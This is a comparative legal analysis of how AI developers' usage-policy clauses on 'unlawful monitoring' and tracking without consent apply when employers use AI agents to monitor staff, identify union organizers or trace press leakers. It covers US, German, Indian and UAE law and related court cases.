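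*López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019) shows when secret monitoring can be acceptable. A supermarket manager near Barcelona had found monthly stock losses that grew from about €8,000 to nearly €25,000. The company installed cameras and told staff about the visible ones at the doors, but not the hidden ones aimed at the checkouts. Within ten days the footage showed employees helping customers and colleagues take goods without paying. The company dismissed 14 people, five of whom complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

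The court applied the *Bărbulescu* factors to video and found no violation of Article 8, by fourteen votes to three. The company had a reasonable suspicion of serious, apparently coordinated theft, the checkouts were open to the public, and few people watched the footage. Warning the staff would probably have defeated the purpose of the surveillance. But the court said that only an overriding need to protect significant interests could justify filming staff without notice, and that a slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough.

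The saleswoman's case is closer to *Bărbulescu*. Her manager wants the content of private conversations, which is more intrusive than ten days of video at a till, and one employee's possible second job is a weaker reason for monitoring than €25,000 a month in missing stock. An employer might argue that an AI agent intrudes less because no human reads the messages it discards. That could help on the question of how many people saw the results, but the agent still reads every message and makes it easy to search a whole year of them.

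### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance or behavior, or for hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

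These duties were due to start in August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the AI Act doesn't require an employer in Munich to announce a high-risk system, but the employer must still comply with the GDPR and involve the works council.

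The delay affects what counts as "unlawful monitoring". From December 2027, secretly using a high-risk system on employees will breach the AI Act even if the employer could justify the search under the GDPR, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Employers will be able to dispute whether a general-purpose agent is "intended" to monitor workers. The Act partly addresses this, because a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can become subject to the heavier duties of a provider.

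### India

India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but most duties of employers and other data users don't apply until May 2027, 18 months after the government published the implementing rules. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board took effect when the rules were published in November 2025, and those on consent managers (registered services through which people manage their consents) follow a year later.

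Even then, the act will leave employers considerable freedom. Consent is its default rule, but section 7 lets an employer use data without consent "for the purposes of employment" or to protect itself from loss or liability. The act requires a notice only when an organization asks for consent, so an employer that relies on section 7 doesn't have to send one. An employee can request a summary of her data only if she gave it voluntarily or with consent. The saleswoman might therefore never be able to use the act to find out about the search.

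The scope of section 7 is unsettled. A broad reading of "the purposes of employment" could cover almost anything a manager wants to know about staff. An employee could argue for a narrower reading based on India's constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), although that right mainly restrains the state. The Board will have to decide how much monitoring is necessary for employment. It can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees for inadequate data security and up to 500 million rupees for most other violations.

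Until May 2027, India's older Information Technology Act and its 2011 rules apply. They require written consent to collect certain sensitive data, such as passwords, health records and biometrics, but not to collect ordinary work chats or badge times. The act's ban on unauthorized access protects the computer's owner, which here is the employer.

The new act could therefore make it easier for an Indian employer that is a customer of Meta to show that it complies with Meta's policy, which requires a right under applicable law to process private information. Today the employer has to argue that the law's silence gives it that right, but from May 2027 it can cite section 7.

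### United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates, the data law that applies to a company depends on where it is registered. Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 covers most private companies. It generally requires consent to process personal data, with exceptions such as performing a contract with the person or meeting obligations under employment law. It has no general exception for an employer's legitimate interests. But companies don't have to comply until six months after the government issues implementing regulations, which were due in 2022 and which it still had not issued in 2025.

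The UAE's federal data law doesn't apply to companies in free zones that have their own data laws. Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have laws modeled closely on the GDPR. An employer there can rely on legitimate interests, but has to tell staff how it uses their data and keep the use proportionate. Since 2023, the DIFC has also required that people be notified when an AI system processes their data. ADGM's regulator can impose fines of up to $28 million.

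Criminal law in the United Arab Emirates applies throughout the country, including in the free zones. Article 44 of the cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021, makes it a crime to use an information system to invade a person's privacy by intercepting, recording or disclosing communications without consent, unless the law permits it. The penalty is at least six months in prison, a fine of 150,000 to 500,000 dirhams (about $41,000 to $136,000), or both.

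The statute has no exception for employers. A company could argue that work chats on its own system aren't private, that reading stored messages isn't interception, or that it intended to protect its business rather than invade anyone's privacy. A signed monitoring policy would strengthen its case considerably, because the offense requires a lack of consent. The handbook line would give it much less protection. A manager who wrongly assumes the monitoring is legal risks prison, while a Delaware employer that forgets to give notice risks a $100 penalty.

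### The four countries compared

The table covers general monitoring law as of December 2026. Separate rules on union activity, whistleblowing and trade secrets can change the result.

| Place | Must the employer give notice? | Does it need consent? | May it ever monitor covertly? | Whom must it consult? | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | No general duty | One party's consent for interception, unless another exception applies; usually none for stored messages on its own system | Yes, especially with stored messages | Nobody, unless a union contract requires it | Up to 5 years in prison and $500,000 for illegal interception |
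| New York, Delaware, Connecticut and Maine | Yes | Generally no, though New York requires acknowledgment and Delaware does for a one-time notice | Connecticut allows it on reasonable grounds of misconduct | Nobody | $100 to $3,000 per violation or offense |
| California | Yes, if the CCPA covers the employer | Not for stored messages on its own system; all parties for recording confidential conversations | Rarely without at least a general notice | Nobody | Civil penalties per violation |
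| Germany | Yes, with narrow exceptions | No, if it has another legal basis | Only on concrete suspicion, and if proportionate | The works council, where one exists | Up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover |
| India | No general duty, before or after May 2027 | Only for listed sensitive data now; not for employment purposes from May 2027 | Yes, in most cases | Nobody | Up to 2.5 billion rupees from May 2027 |
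| UAE, outside the financial free zones | Not yet under the data law | Yes for private communications, under criminal law | Risky, unless the law permits it | Nobody | At least 6 months in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams, or both |
| DIFC and ADGM | Yes | Not under their data laws, but federal criminal law still applies | Only in narrow cases | Nobody | Regulators' fines, up to $28 million in ADGM, plus federal criminal penalties |

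## What does each wording do when an employer wants to find union organizers?

In most American states, an employer may read staff chats stored on its own server, but federal labor law generally forbids reading them to find out who wants a union. A search that monitoring law allows can therefore be unlawful because of its purpose. The four countries protect organizers to very different degrees, so a policy that bans only unlawful monitoring prohibits much more in some of them than in others.

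### The American ban on spying

The National Labor Relations Act applies to most private employers in the United States. Section 7 gives employees the right to form and join unions and to act together for better pay and conditions. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who use this right. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, treats spying on union activity as interference. The NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))* defines spying as "doing something out of the ordinary to observe the activity".

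A supervisor who notices someone handing out union leaflets in the canteen isn't spying, because the activity is open and supervisors often go there. The agent's search in the union case is clearly out of the ordinary, because it goes through chats and badge records that managers wouldn't normally read, looking for people who haven't made their support public.

An employer can break the law without punishing anyone. Abruzzo (2022), in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, a memo to the NLRB's regional offices, explains that employers often retaliate against organizers, so employees have a right to keep their union activity confidential. People who think their boss has a list of supporters are less likely to come to a meeting. For the same reason, an employer can break the law merely by creating the impression of surveillance, for example by telling staff that the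 security cameras are recording their union activity.

An employer can also break the law by searching data it already holds. In *AdvancePierre Foods* (2018), the NLRB ruled against a company that had reviewed break-room footage to see who was distributing union literature, and an appeals court enforced the decision in 2020. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Don't Pull The Tapes*, the company disciplined two employees seen on the archived tapes. An agent that searches last month's chats for organizers is doing the same kind of review with text.

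Courts disagree about how much harm surveillance must threaten before it breaks the law. The Congressional Research Service describes the general test as whether the conduct "reasonably tends" to restrain or coerce employees, whatever its actual effect. In *Starbucks Corporation versus National Labor Relations Board*, Higginson (2026) applied that test strictly for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A store manager in Wichita had told one employee that there was "talk going around" about a union, and another that a vote for a union would affect everyone at the store. The NLRB found that the manager had created an unlawful impression of surveillance.

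The court refused to enforce that finding. It thought employees had probably discussed the union openly in the store and the manager had revealed only a general awareness of this. It also held that surveillance, or the impression of it, breaks the law only if it tends to interfere with employees' rights. In a footnote, Higginson cites decisions from two other appeals courts holding that surveillance is not enough without evidence of its consequences.

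An employer could use this reasoning to argue that a secret search does not restrain employees who never learn of it. The argument has some force, but the Starbucks case concerned a manager's remarks, not a search for names. An older Fifth Circuit decision, *Hendrix* (1963), treated an employer's secret snooping as a sign that employees faced retaliation. Abruzzo also cites a 1941 appeals ruling that covert surveillance is as unlawful as open surveillance. The employer in the union case would most likely lose, though perhaps not in every court. It has some choice of court, because a company can challenge an NLRB order wherever it does business, and that may be outside the Fifth Circuit, as Wichita is.

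### The 2022 memo and its withdrawal

Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel and chief prosecutor, issued the memo, known as GC 23-02, in October 2022. Part of it restated existing law. An employer breaks the law if it installs new monitoring in response to organizing or uses existing technology to discover it. If an employer relies on AI to discipline staff and the algorithm bases its decisions on union activity, the software's supplier may be liable too.

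In the memo, Abruzzo also proposed that the NLRB presume a violation whenever an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organizing. CHRO Association's *NLRB General Counsel Targets Electronic Monitoring* objected that this would presume employers guilty. An employer could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, and the NLRB would then have weighed that need against employees' rights. Even an employer that won would usually have had to tell staff what technology it used and why.

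The proposal never became law, because a general counsel can only ask the NLRB to adopt a rule. The NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* lists GC 23-02 as rescinded on February 14, 2025. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026) reports that the current general counsel, Crystal Carey, has confirmed the withdrawal.

Withdrawing the memo didn't overturn the decisions it cited. In August 2026 Carey listed precedents for the NLRB to reconsider, including rules on severance agreements, dress codes and compulsory anti-union meetings. None of those described in Dinsmore's *NLRB’s General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges* is about spying on organizers. The precedents could still change, because the NLRB has had a 3–1 Republican majority since August, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. But for now, the withdrawal mainly helps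 employers that monitor everyone for productivity. An employer that searches for organizers is in much the same legal position as in 2022.

### Excluded workers and weak remedies

The act excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers and domestic workers in private homes. Other laws cover government, railroad and airline employees. Some states protect groups that the federal act leaves out; California, for example, has protected farm workers' organizing since 1975.

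For workers the act does cover, the remedies are modest. The NLRB can't fine an employer for spying, but it can order the employer to stop and to post a notice about employees' rights. If the employer dismissed someone for organizing, the NLRB can also order reinstatement and back pay. In the Starbucks case, it ordered the company to post a notice and not to break the law again "in any like or related manner". The appeals court ruled in September 2026, more than four years after the April 2022 meetings.

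The NLRB also can't open a case until somebody files a charge, and employees are unlikely to file one about a search they never discover. A separate law should make some of this spending public. According to Abruzzo, employers must generally report to the Department of Labor what they spend on technology to gather information about employees' activities in a labor dispute, but an employer that wants to keep its search secret has little reason to file the report.

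### Germany

Article 9(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees everyone in every occupation the right to form associations to improve working conditions. Most constitutional rights bind only the state, but this one also voids private agreements that restrict it and makes measures aimed at restricting it unlawful. An employer that searches for organizers in order to stop them would therefore violate the constitution.

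Article 9 of the GDPR adds a second prohibition, on processing personal data that reveals trade union membership. An employer can't get around this by relying on its legitimate interests. It needs one of the article's listed exceptions, such as explicit consent, a duty under employment law or a legal claim. To deduct dues, for example, an employer may need to know who belongs to a union, but that wouldn't justify searching for organizers.

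In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact, so it can apply even if the agent only guesses who supports a union and never sees a membership card. Supporting a union is not quite the same as belonging to one, so the employer would still have a narrow argument under the GDPR. That argument fails under the constitution, which protects people who are still trying to build a union.

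German courts have restricted even open questions about union membership. During pay negotiations in 2010, a Munich transport company asked its employees whether they belonged to the train drivers' union. In 2014 the Federal Labor Court found that this interfered with the union's freedom of association, because the answers would reveal how much support the union had during the negotiations. The union still lost its case because it had asked for a ban on such questions in all circumstances. If an employer may not ask its staff this question during negotiations, it would have great difficulty defending the use of an AI agent to find out secretly.

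### India

India replaced its main labor laws with four new codes on November 21, 2025. According to Shroff and Gandhi (2026), in *India’s new Labour Codes*, these apply to employers of every size and sector. The Industrial Relations Code now contains the rules on unions, and the constitution separately guarantees the right to form them.

The code bans a list of unfair labor practices. One entry forbids interfering with workers who organize, in words close to those of the American act, and then gives examples such as threatening to dismiss people who join a union. Spying is not among the examples. A worker could argue that they only illustrate a general ban, as they do in the United States. An employer could argue that the words introducing them, "that is to say", make them a complete list. Without a ruling, it is unclear whether a secret search for organizers is an unfair labor practice.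 If the employer used the search to dismiss people for joining a union, the dismissals would be much easier to challenge.

According to PRS Legislative Research's *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026*, the central government's new rules also omit several matters that the code requires it to regulate, so union regulations from 1938 seem to remain in force. A developer trying to determine an Indian union's legal position might have to consult both the new rules and the 1938 regulations.

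### United Arab Emirates

Sources differ on whether unions are illegal in the United Arab Emirates. The International Trade Union Confederation's country profile, *United Arab Emirates*, describes freedom of association as prohibited. Kantaria writes in a guide for employers, also titled *United Arab Emirates*, that the law doesn't explicitly outlaw unions but doesn't permit or recognize them either. The difference matters little to an organizer, because by both accounts no union can gain legal standing and nothing protects a person who tries to start one.

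The UAE government's *Employment laws and regulations in the private sector* lists the forbidden grounds for discrimination as race, color, sex, religion, national or social origin and disability, so an employer may apparently dismiss someone for organizing without breaking that rule. Organizers can also face penalties beyond dismissal. The ITUC reports that migrant workers, who make up most of the workforce, may not strike, and that the authorities can ban strikers from working for a year and in some cases deport them. Its examples are about ten years old, but Kantaria likewise finds no right to strike.

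The Dubai International Financial Centre's data protection law copies the European list of sensitive data, which includes trade union membership. A company there therefore has to take special care with information about who belongs to a union, even though the United Arab Emirates' labor law doesn't recognize unions.

### The wider pattern

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, protects the right to organize in its Convention 87 and protects workers from punishment for organizing in its Convention 98. Of the four countries, only Germany has ratified both. The conventions bind governments, so even in Germany they wouldn't by themselves make an employer's search unlawful.

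The ITUC's Global Rights Index (2026) rates 151 countries from 1 (sporadic violations of workers' rights) to 5 (no guarantee of rights), with a 5+ for places where the rule of law has broken down. Germany gets a 1, the United States a 4, and India and the United Arab Emirates a 5. The United States is also on a watchlist of countries whose rating may soon get worse, partly because President Trump's dismissal of an NLRB member in early 2025 left the agency unable to decide cases for the rest of the year.

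The index comes from a union federation and relies on reports from its member unions, so employers and governments would dispute some of its ratings. It also measures workers' rights in general, not surveillance. Still, it shows that German conditions are unusual, since in 75 percent of the countries the law or the authorities deny some workers the right to form or join a union. A developer that bans only unlawful monitoring can't assume that most countries have a labor law its clause can rely on.

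### The eight results

The table applies two clauses to the union case. World Labs' ban on "unlawful monitoring" is the example of a clause that depends on local law, and Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent is the example of one that applies regardless of local law. The organizers are assumed to be ordinary employees, and the company is assumed to have no office in the Emirates' financial free zones.

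| Country | Ban on "unlawful monitoring" | Ban on tracking "without that person's consent" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Forbidden, because spying on organizers violates the National Labor Relations Act. An employer could contest this in some appeals courts. | Forbidden. Nobody has to show that the search tended to coerce anyone. |
| Germany | Forbidden by the constitution and the GDPR. | Forbidden. A works council's approval can't replace each employee's consent. |
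| India | Uncertain. Monitoring law mostly allows the search, and the labor code doesn't list spying as an unfair practice. | Forbidden, even if Indian law lets the employer do without consent. |
| United Arab Emirates | Uncertain for chats, which criminal law may protect. Probably permitted for badge records. | Forbidden, although the law doesn't recognize unions. |

The results in the last column assume that the employees have not consented. An employer could dispute this if all its staff had signed a contract allowing it to analyze their messages, though that argument would be weakest in Germany.

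The first clause helps organizers least in the United Arab Emirates, where discovery could harm them most. It protects them there only if their chats count as private communications, and then for reasons unrelated to unions. The second clause withholds the model but leaves the employer free to look for organizers by other means. A defender of World Labs' wording could object that an AI company has no business creating union rights in a country whose government has chosen not to, but withholding the model doesn't create any.

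Other developers' wordings would change some of these results:

- Anthropic's privacy clause covers only privacy laws, so the American case would fall to its general rule on illegal activity.
- OpenAI has no surveillance rule that depends on the law, but OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid any use that violates applicable laws, which leads to the same answers as World Labs' clause.
- Microsoft's ban on predictive profiling would apply if the employer treated the people on the list worse as a result.
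- Meta's rule requires a legal right to infer private information, which the employer would lack in Germany and very probably in the United States.

OpenAI's policy also forbids using its services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to form and join trade unions, so this rule fits the union case better than any privacy clause. The rule concerns the purpose of the search, and it would apply even to employees who had consented to monitoring. An employer in Dubai could object that the policy doesn't define human rights or mention the declaration.

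Anthropic's policy mentions unions only in its rule on biometric data. Its rule against discrimination names eight protected attributes, including religion, caste and disability, but not union membership. The list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic could still interpret the rule to cover union membership. For now, the tracking clause protects an organizer only as it protects anyone else whose messages the employer reads.

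### If the agent reads only public posts

American law probably still forbids the search if the agent reads only what employees post publicly on social media. The exception for open activity covers what a supervisor happens to see, and in *National Captioning Institute* (2019) the NLRB ruled that an employer had broken the law by deliberately monitoring union supporters' Facebook posts. Using an agent to check every employee's account for signs of union support is at least as deliberate.

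In Germany, the GDPR's ban on processing union data has an exception for facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This would cover a woman who announces that she is a union representative, but hardly a man who liked a photograph of a picket line. The employer would still need a general legal basis for collecting the posts, and the constitution forbids the search if the aim is to stop the union. India's data protection act won't apply to information that people have made public themselves, which leaves only the uncertain labor rule. In the United Arab Emirates, the crime of intercepting private communications wouldn't normally cover public posts, and World Labs' clause would most likely permit the search.

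Anthropic's tracking clause covers "online activities" and has no exception for public ones, so it still forbids the search everywhere. Under OpenAI's first privacy rule, the employer could argue that a public post isn't private, though support for a union may still be sensitive. The second rule would apply either way, since it forbids "inferring sensitive attributes" and doesn't mention where the information came from.

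### If the agent scores sites instead of people

An employer could also ask the agent which of its sites is most likely to unionize, and tell it to leave out names. In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, was doing something similar with a heat map that rated the risk of unionization at each store. The rating combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, distance to the nearest union office and poverty in the surrounding area. The report drew public criticism but led to no known ruling against the company.

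A ban on tracking people does not clearly cover such a map. Anthropic exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis", and its rule on scores covers only scores for individuals. OpenAI's privacy rules also protect individuals. Anthropic withdraws its exemption if the customer uses the analysis for a prohibited purpose, so it could object if the company used the map to decide whom to investigate. The exemption would probably apply if the company used the map only to decide where managers should hold meetings about the drawbacks of unions.

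What the agent reads makes a big difference under American law. A map based on turnover and local poverty is probably lawful, because it doesn't involve observing anyone's union activity. If the agent calculates the score by counting messages about unions, the employer is using its systems to discover organizing, which the NLRB forbids even if the result contains no names. World Labs' clause, which depends on the law, would then forbid a score that Anthropic's exemption may allow, so it could be the stricter of the two here.

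The same goes for Germany. Truly anonymous results fall outside the GDPR, but the agent has to process each employee's messages to produce them.

### If labor law excludes the workers

The organizers may be independent contractors. Amazon classifies its Flex drivers, who deliver parcels in their own cars, as contractors. In September 2020, Vice reported that Amazon had been monitoring closed Facebook groups where these drivers discussed complaints and planned protests. Amazon responded that one team's methods had not met its standards and that the team had stopped.

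If the drivers really are contractors, the National Labor Relations Act doesn't forbid this monitoring, and World Labs' clause applies only if another law forbids it, such as a state privacy law or the ban on unauthorized access to accounts. If the NLRB later decides that the company misclassified them, the act protected them all along and the monitoring was unlawful when it happened. The developer would have to settle the drivers' employment status before it could apply its clause.

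Monitoring supervisors causes a similar problem inside the office. The act doesn't protect a team leader who has the power to discipline staff, but it does protect the people who write to her. An agent that reads her chats to learn whether she supports a union will also read their messages.

India excludes managers, as well as supervisors paid above a set limit. The new code raised that limit to 18,000 rupees a month, which is presumably why The Statesman's *Centre revamps Industrial Relations Code* reports that the definition of "workers" now includes supervisory staff. Many supervisors in a large company's office still earn more than the limit. The exclusion has little effect in Germany, because the constitution covers every occupation and the GDPR covers everyone. It also has little effect in the United Arab Emirates, where labor law doesn't protect organizers.

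Consent clauses avoid these classification questions. Anthropic's protects "a person", so it doesn't matter whether a driver is an employee or a team leader counts as a supervisor.

### What happened to employers that watched unions

In 2020 Amazon advertised for analysts to track "labor organizing threats", then withdrew the advertisements and called the wording a mistake. Neither the advertisements nor the monitoring of Flex drivers led to a known ruling, but more ordinary surveillance by a security guard did. On July 2, 2026, according to a weekly summary by the NLRB (2026), the agency found that a guard working for Amazon on Staten Island had surveilled an employee's union activities and confiscated union literature, and that a second guard had created the impression of surveillance. It dismissed a claim that Amazon had unlawfully fired an employee.

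That case concerned guards and leaflets, so it doesn't show how the NLRB would treat an AI agent. The ITUC names digital surveillance as one of three global trends in 2026 and warns that AI tools can flag workers who discuss unions. Its country examples are less high-tech, and most involve governments. In one from India, a platform company blocked a worker's account in September 2025 after she described how a customer had harassed her. According to the unions, the company reinstated her only after she promised to keep quiet and named the colleagues she had told. A company can get names this way without an AI agent, though an agent would be faster and the worker might never know.

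In June 2021, a court in Versailles fined IKEA's French subsidiary €1 million and gave its former chief executive a two-year suspended sentence and a €50,000 fine. Managers had used private investigators and confidential police records to gather information on employees and job applicants, including union activists. The convictions were for illegally obtaining personal data, not for violating union rights. Anthropic's privacy clause, which depends on whether the conduct is lawful, would therefore cover the French case but probably not the American one.

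British law once had a gap on the blacklisting of union activists. For years, the Consulting Association kept files on construction workers, many of them union activists, and more than 40 building firms paid to check names against the files. Workers on the list could go years without finding a job and never learn why. The data protection regulator raided the association's office in 2009 and found files on about 3,200 people. A court fined the man who ran it £5,000 for failing to register as a handler of personal data.

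Parliament authorized a ban on union blacklists in 1999, but the government didn't bring one into force until 2010, after the raid. In 2016 several of the largest firms apologized and settled with hundreds of workers, at a reported cost of about £75 million including legal fees. If those firms had used an AI model in 2008 under a ban on "unlawful monitoring", its developer would have had to rely on general data protection rules to show a violation, because no blacklisting law was in force. Under a ban on tracking people without their consent, the developer would have had to show only that the workers hadn't been asked.

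## What does each wording do when an employer wants to find the source of a leak?

A company whose confidential documents turn up in a newspaper usually has a good reason to find out how they got there, unlike the building firms that checked names against a blacklist to see who was active in a union. But the leaker may be a whistleblower, and the law may protect her.

Suppose the journalist's story in the leak case quotes an internal test report on a new battery. Managers know what the report says, but not who leaked it, why, or whether the leaker had complained to a regulator first. Any of these facts can decide whether the law protects the leaker. The company therefore has to choose how to search before it knows whether the leaker is a thief or a protected whistleblower.

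Doing nothing about a leak also has legal risks. American and EU law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignores a leak may weaken its later claims. If the documents contain personal data and the leak puts people at risk, the GDPR gives the company 72 hours to report it to the regulator. India's securities regulator requires listed companies to have written procedures for investigating leaks of price-sensitive information and to report the results to it. None of these duties requires a company to read all its employees' messages.

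### Few American laws protect a leak to the press

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a rule that comes close to forbidding some searches for whistleblowers. Rule 21F-17, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation.

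The SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017) describes how the agency applied this rule to HomeStreet, a Seattle financial company. When the SEC asked for accounting documents in April 2015, HomeStreet assumed that somebody had complained and tried to find out who. It suggested to one suspect that it might refuse to pay his legal costs. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Settles Another Action Involving Whistleblowers*, it also repeatedly asked a former executive's lawyer whether his client was the whistleblower before it paid the lawyer's bill. HomeStreet paid $500,000 to settle both the whistleblower and accounting charges.

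The SEC objected to several steps together, including severance agreements that made former employees waive whistleblower awards, so the case doesn't establish that a secret search of messages would break the rule. A search can hardly impede someone who never learns of it, although staff who come to expect such searches may decide not to call the SEC. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it does little for an employee who went straight to a journalist.

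The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has a similar limit. Its immunity, whose opening appears in Lexaris' *Exceptions to prohibitions*, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney. They must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files. A journalist who prints a secret isn't keeping it in confidence, so a person who leaked it to one would struggle to rely on the act's coverage of disclosure to officials "directly or indirectly".

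Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with its computer controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the auditors. It held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report fraud, covers reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress but not to the press.

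Labor law gives more protection to people who talk to reporters, provided they talk about their work. Under the National Labor Relations Act, employees who act together over pay and conditions may also take their complaints to the public. In *DirecTV v. NLRB* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the NLRB's ruling in favor of technicians whom a contractor had fired after they told a Florida television station about a pay policy they thought unfair. If the leaked battery report showed that factory staff were breathing toxic fumes, a group of them who gave it to a journalist could argue that the act protected them. An engineer who acted alone out of concern for customers would have a much weaker argument.

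Under California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, companies that develop the most advanced AI models may not prevent employees from disclosing activities that pose a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over them or authorized investigators, according to the National Law Review. The press is again not on the list. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who saw the same evidence would need some other legal protection.

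Federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August 2026. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 about the limits of ordinary whistleblower law. That law protects people who report violations, and the risks the employees feared weren't yet illegal.

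Most of these American laws restrict what an employer can do to a whistleblower after finding her, but place far fewer limits on how it looks for her. A clause that bans only "unlawful monitoring" may therefore permit the search even if the law forbids firing her afterward. World Labs' broader rule on illegal uses applies only after the agent has identified her.

### The European rules

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, financial services and the environment. Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. The people who run it may not reveal a whistleblower's identity, or any information that could identify her, to anyone else without her explicit consent. There are limited exceptions, such as a legal duty to disclose it in an investigation.

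The directive also forbids retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and bad references. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes the employer retaliated, and the employer has to prove otherwise.

A person who goes to the press gets this protection only in certain cases. She is protected if she has already reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, usually three months. She is also protected if she goes straight to the press with reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little. A battery that catches fire in people's homes would probably meet the danger condition.

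Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act has applied these rules since July 2023 and extends them to reports of any crime. Deliberately retaliating or breaching confidentiality can lead to a fine of up to €50,000. The confidentiality duty binds the people who receive reports, so it doesn't obviously stop a security department from looking for someone who spoke to a newspaper. But the employer may not know that this person first went to a regulator, because the regulator has to keep their identity confidential.

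Trade secret law has its own exception. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, a company can't win a claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" includes acts that aren't crimes. Germany's version is slightly more generous to leakers, because the disclosure only has to be suited to protecting the public interest, whatever the leaker's motive.

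The European Court of Human Rights has gone further. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), an employee of the accounting firm PwC had given a journalist 16 documents, mostly clients' tax returns, and the Luxembourg courts had fined him €1,000. Although the arrangements in the documents were legal, the court held by twelve votes to five that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because the public interest in the disclosure outweighed the harm. A European employee who reveals a danger that no law yet forbids therefore has a better argument than the AI researchers who signed the 2024 letter.

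### India and the United Arab Emirates

From May 2027, section 7(i) of India's data protection act will let employers process personal data without consent to protect themselves from loss or liability. Its examples, which include preventing corporate espionage and keeping trade secrets confidential, fit the leak case almost exactly. A leak to a journalist isn't espionage in the usual sense, but the rest of the wording is broad enough to cover it.

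Indian law gives a leaker little protection against this. The Whistle Blowers Protection Act of 2014 covers complaints about public servants, and more than ten years later the government still hadn't brought it into force. Listed companies must have a channel for employees' concerns and safeguards against retaliation for using it. The securities regulator also protects informants who report insider trading to it. None of these protections covers an engineer at a private company who takes a test report to a newspaper.

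In the United Arab Emirates, the leak may be a crime. The penal code punishes people who disclose a secret they learned through their job, unless the law or the secret's owner permits the disclosure. The penalty is at least one year in prison, a fine of at least 20,000 dirhams (about $5,400), or both. An employer may also dismiss a worker without notice for revealing industrial secrets if the employer loses money as a result.

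The Emirates' two financial free zones, the DIFC and the ADGM, protect people who report wrongdoing through recognized channels such as a regulator. Their rules don't cover an ordinary leak to a newspaper. Private-sector employees outside the zones have no general equivalent to these protections.

### The leak case in the four countries

The table shows how the two clauses from the union case apply to the basic leak case. The agent checks who opened the files, then reads those people's messages for signs of contact with the press. The employees haven't consented, and the company has no office in the Emirates' financial free zones.

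| Country | Ban on "unlawful monitoring" | Ban on tracking "without that person's consent" |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly permitted. Labor law could forbid it if the company is looking for employees who spoke out together about pay or conditions. | Forbidden, although the company owns the documents and the mail server. |
| Germany | The log check is probably permitted. Reading messages is forbidden unless the company has a concrete suspicion against the person. | Forbidden, even with a concrete suspicion. |
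| India | Permitted in most cases, and easier to defend from May 2027. | Forbidden, even after section 7(i) takes effect. |
| United Arab Emirates | The log check is probably permitted. Reading messages may be a crime. | Forbidden, although the leak may be a crime too. |

In the United States, World Labs' clause forbids the search for organizers and mostly permits the search for the leaker, a distinction many people would also make. It treats the two cases much more alike in India and the Emirates, because the law there does little to protect either group. Anthropic's clause treats both requests the same way in all four countries, so an employer investigating a serious theft gets no more help than one that wants to stop a union.

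Other policies fall between the two. OpenAI's first privacy rule would forbid reading private messages without the writer's authorization, but it may allow the log check, since a record of who opened a company file is hardly private information. Meta's rule requires a legal right to infer private information, and the fact that someone knows a reporter could count as private. An Indian employer will find the legal right easier to prove once section 7(i) applies.

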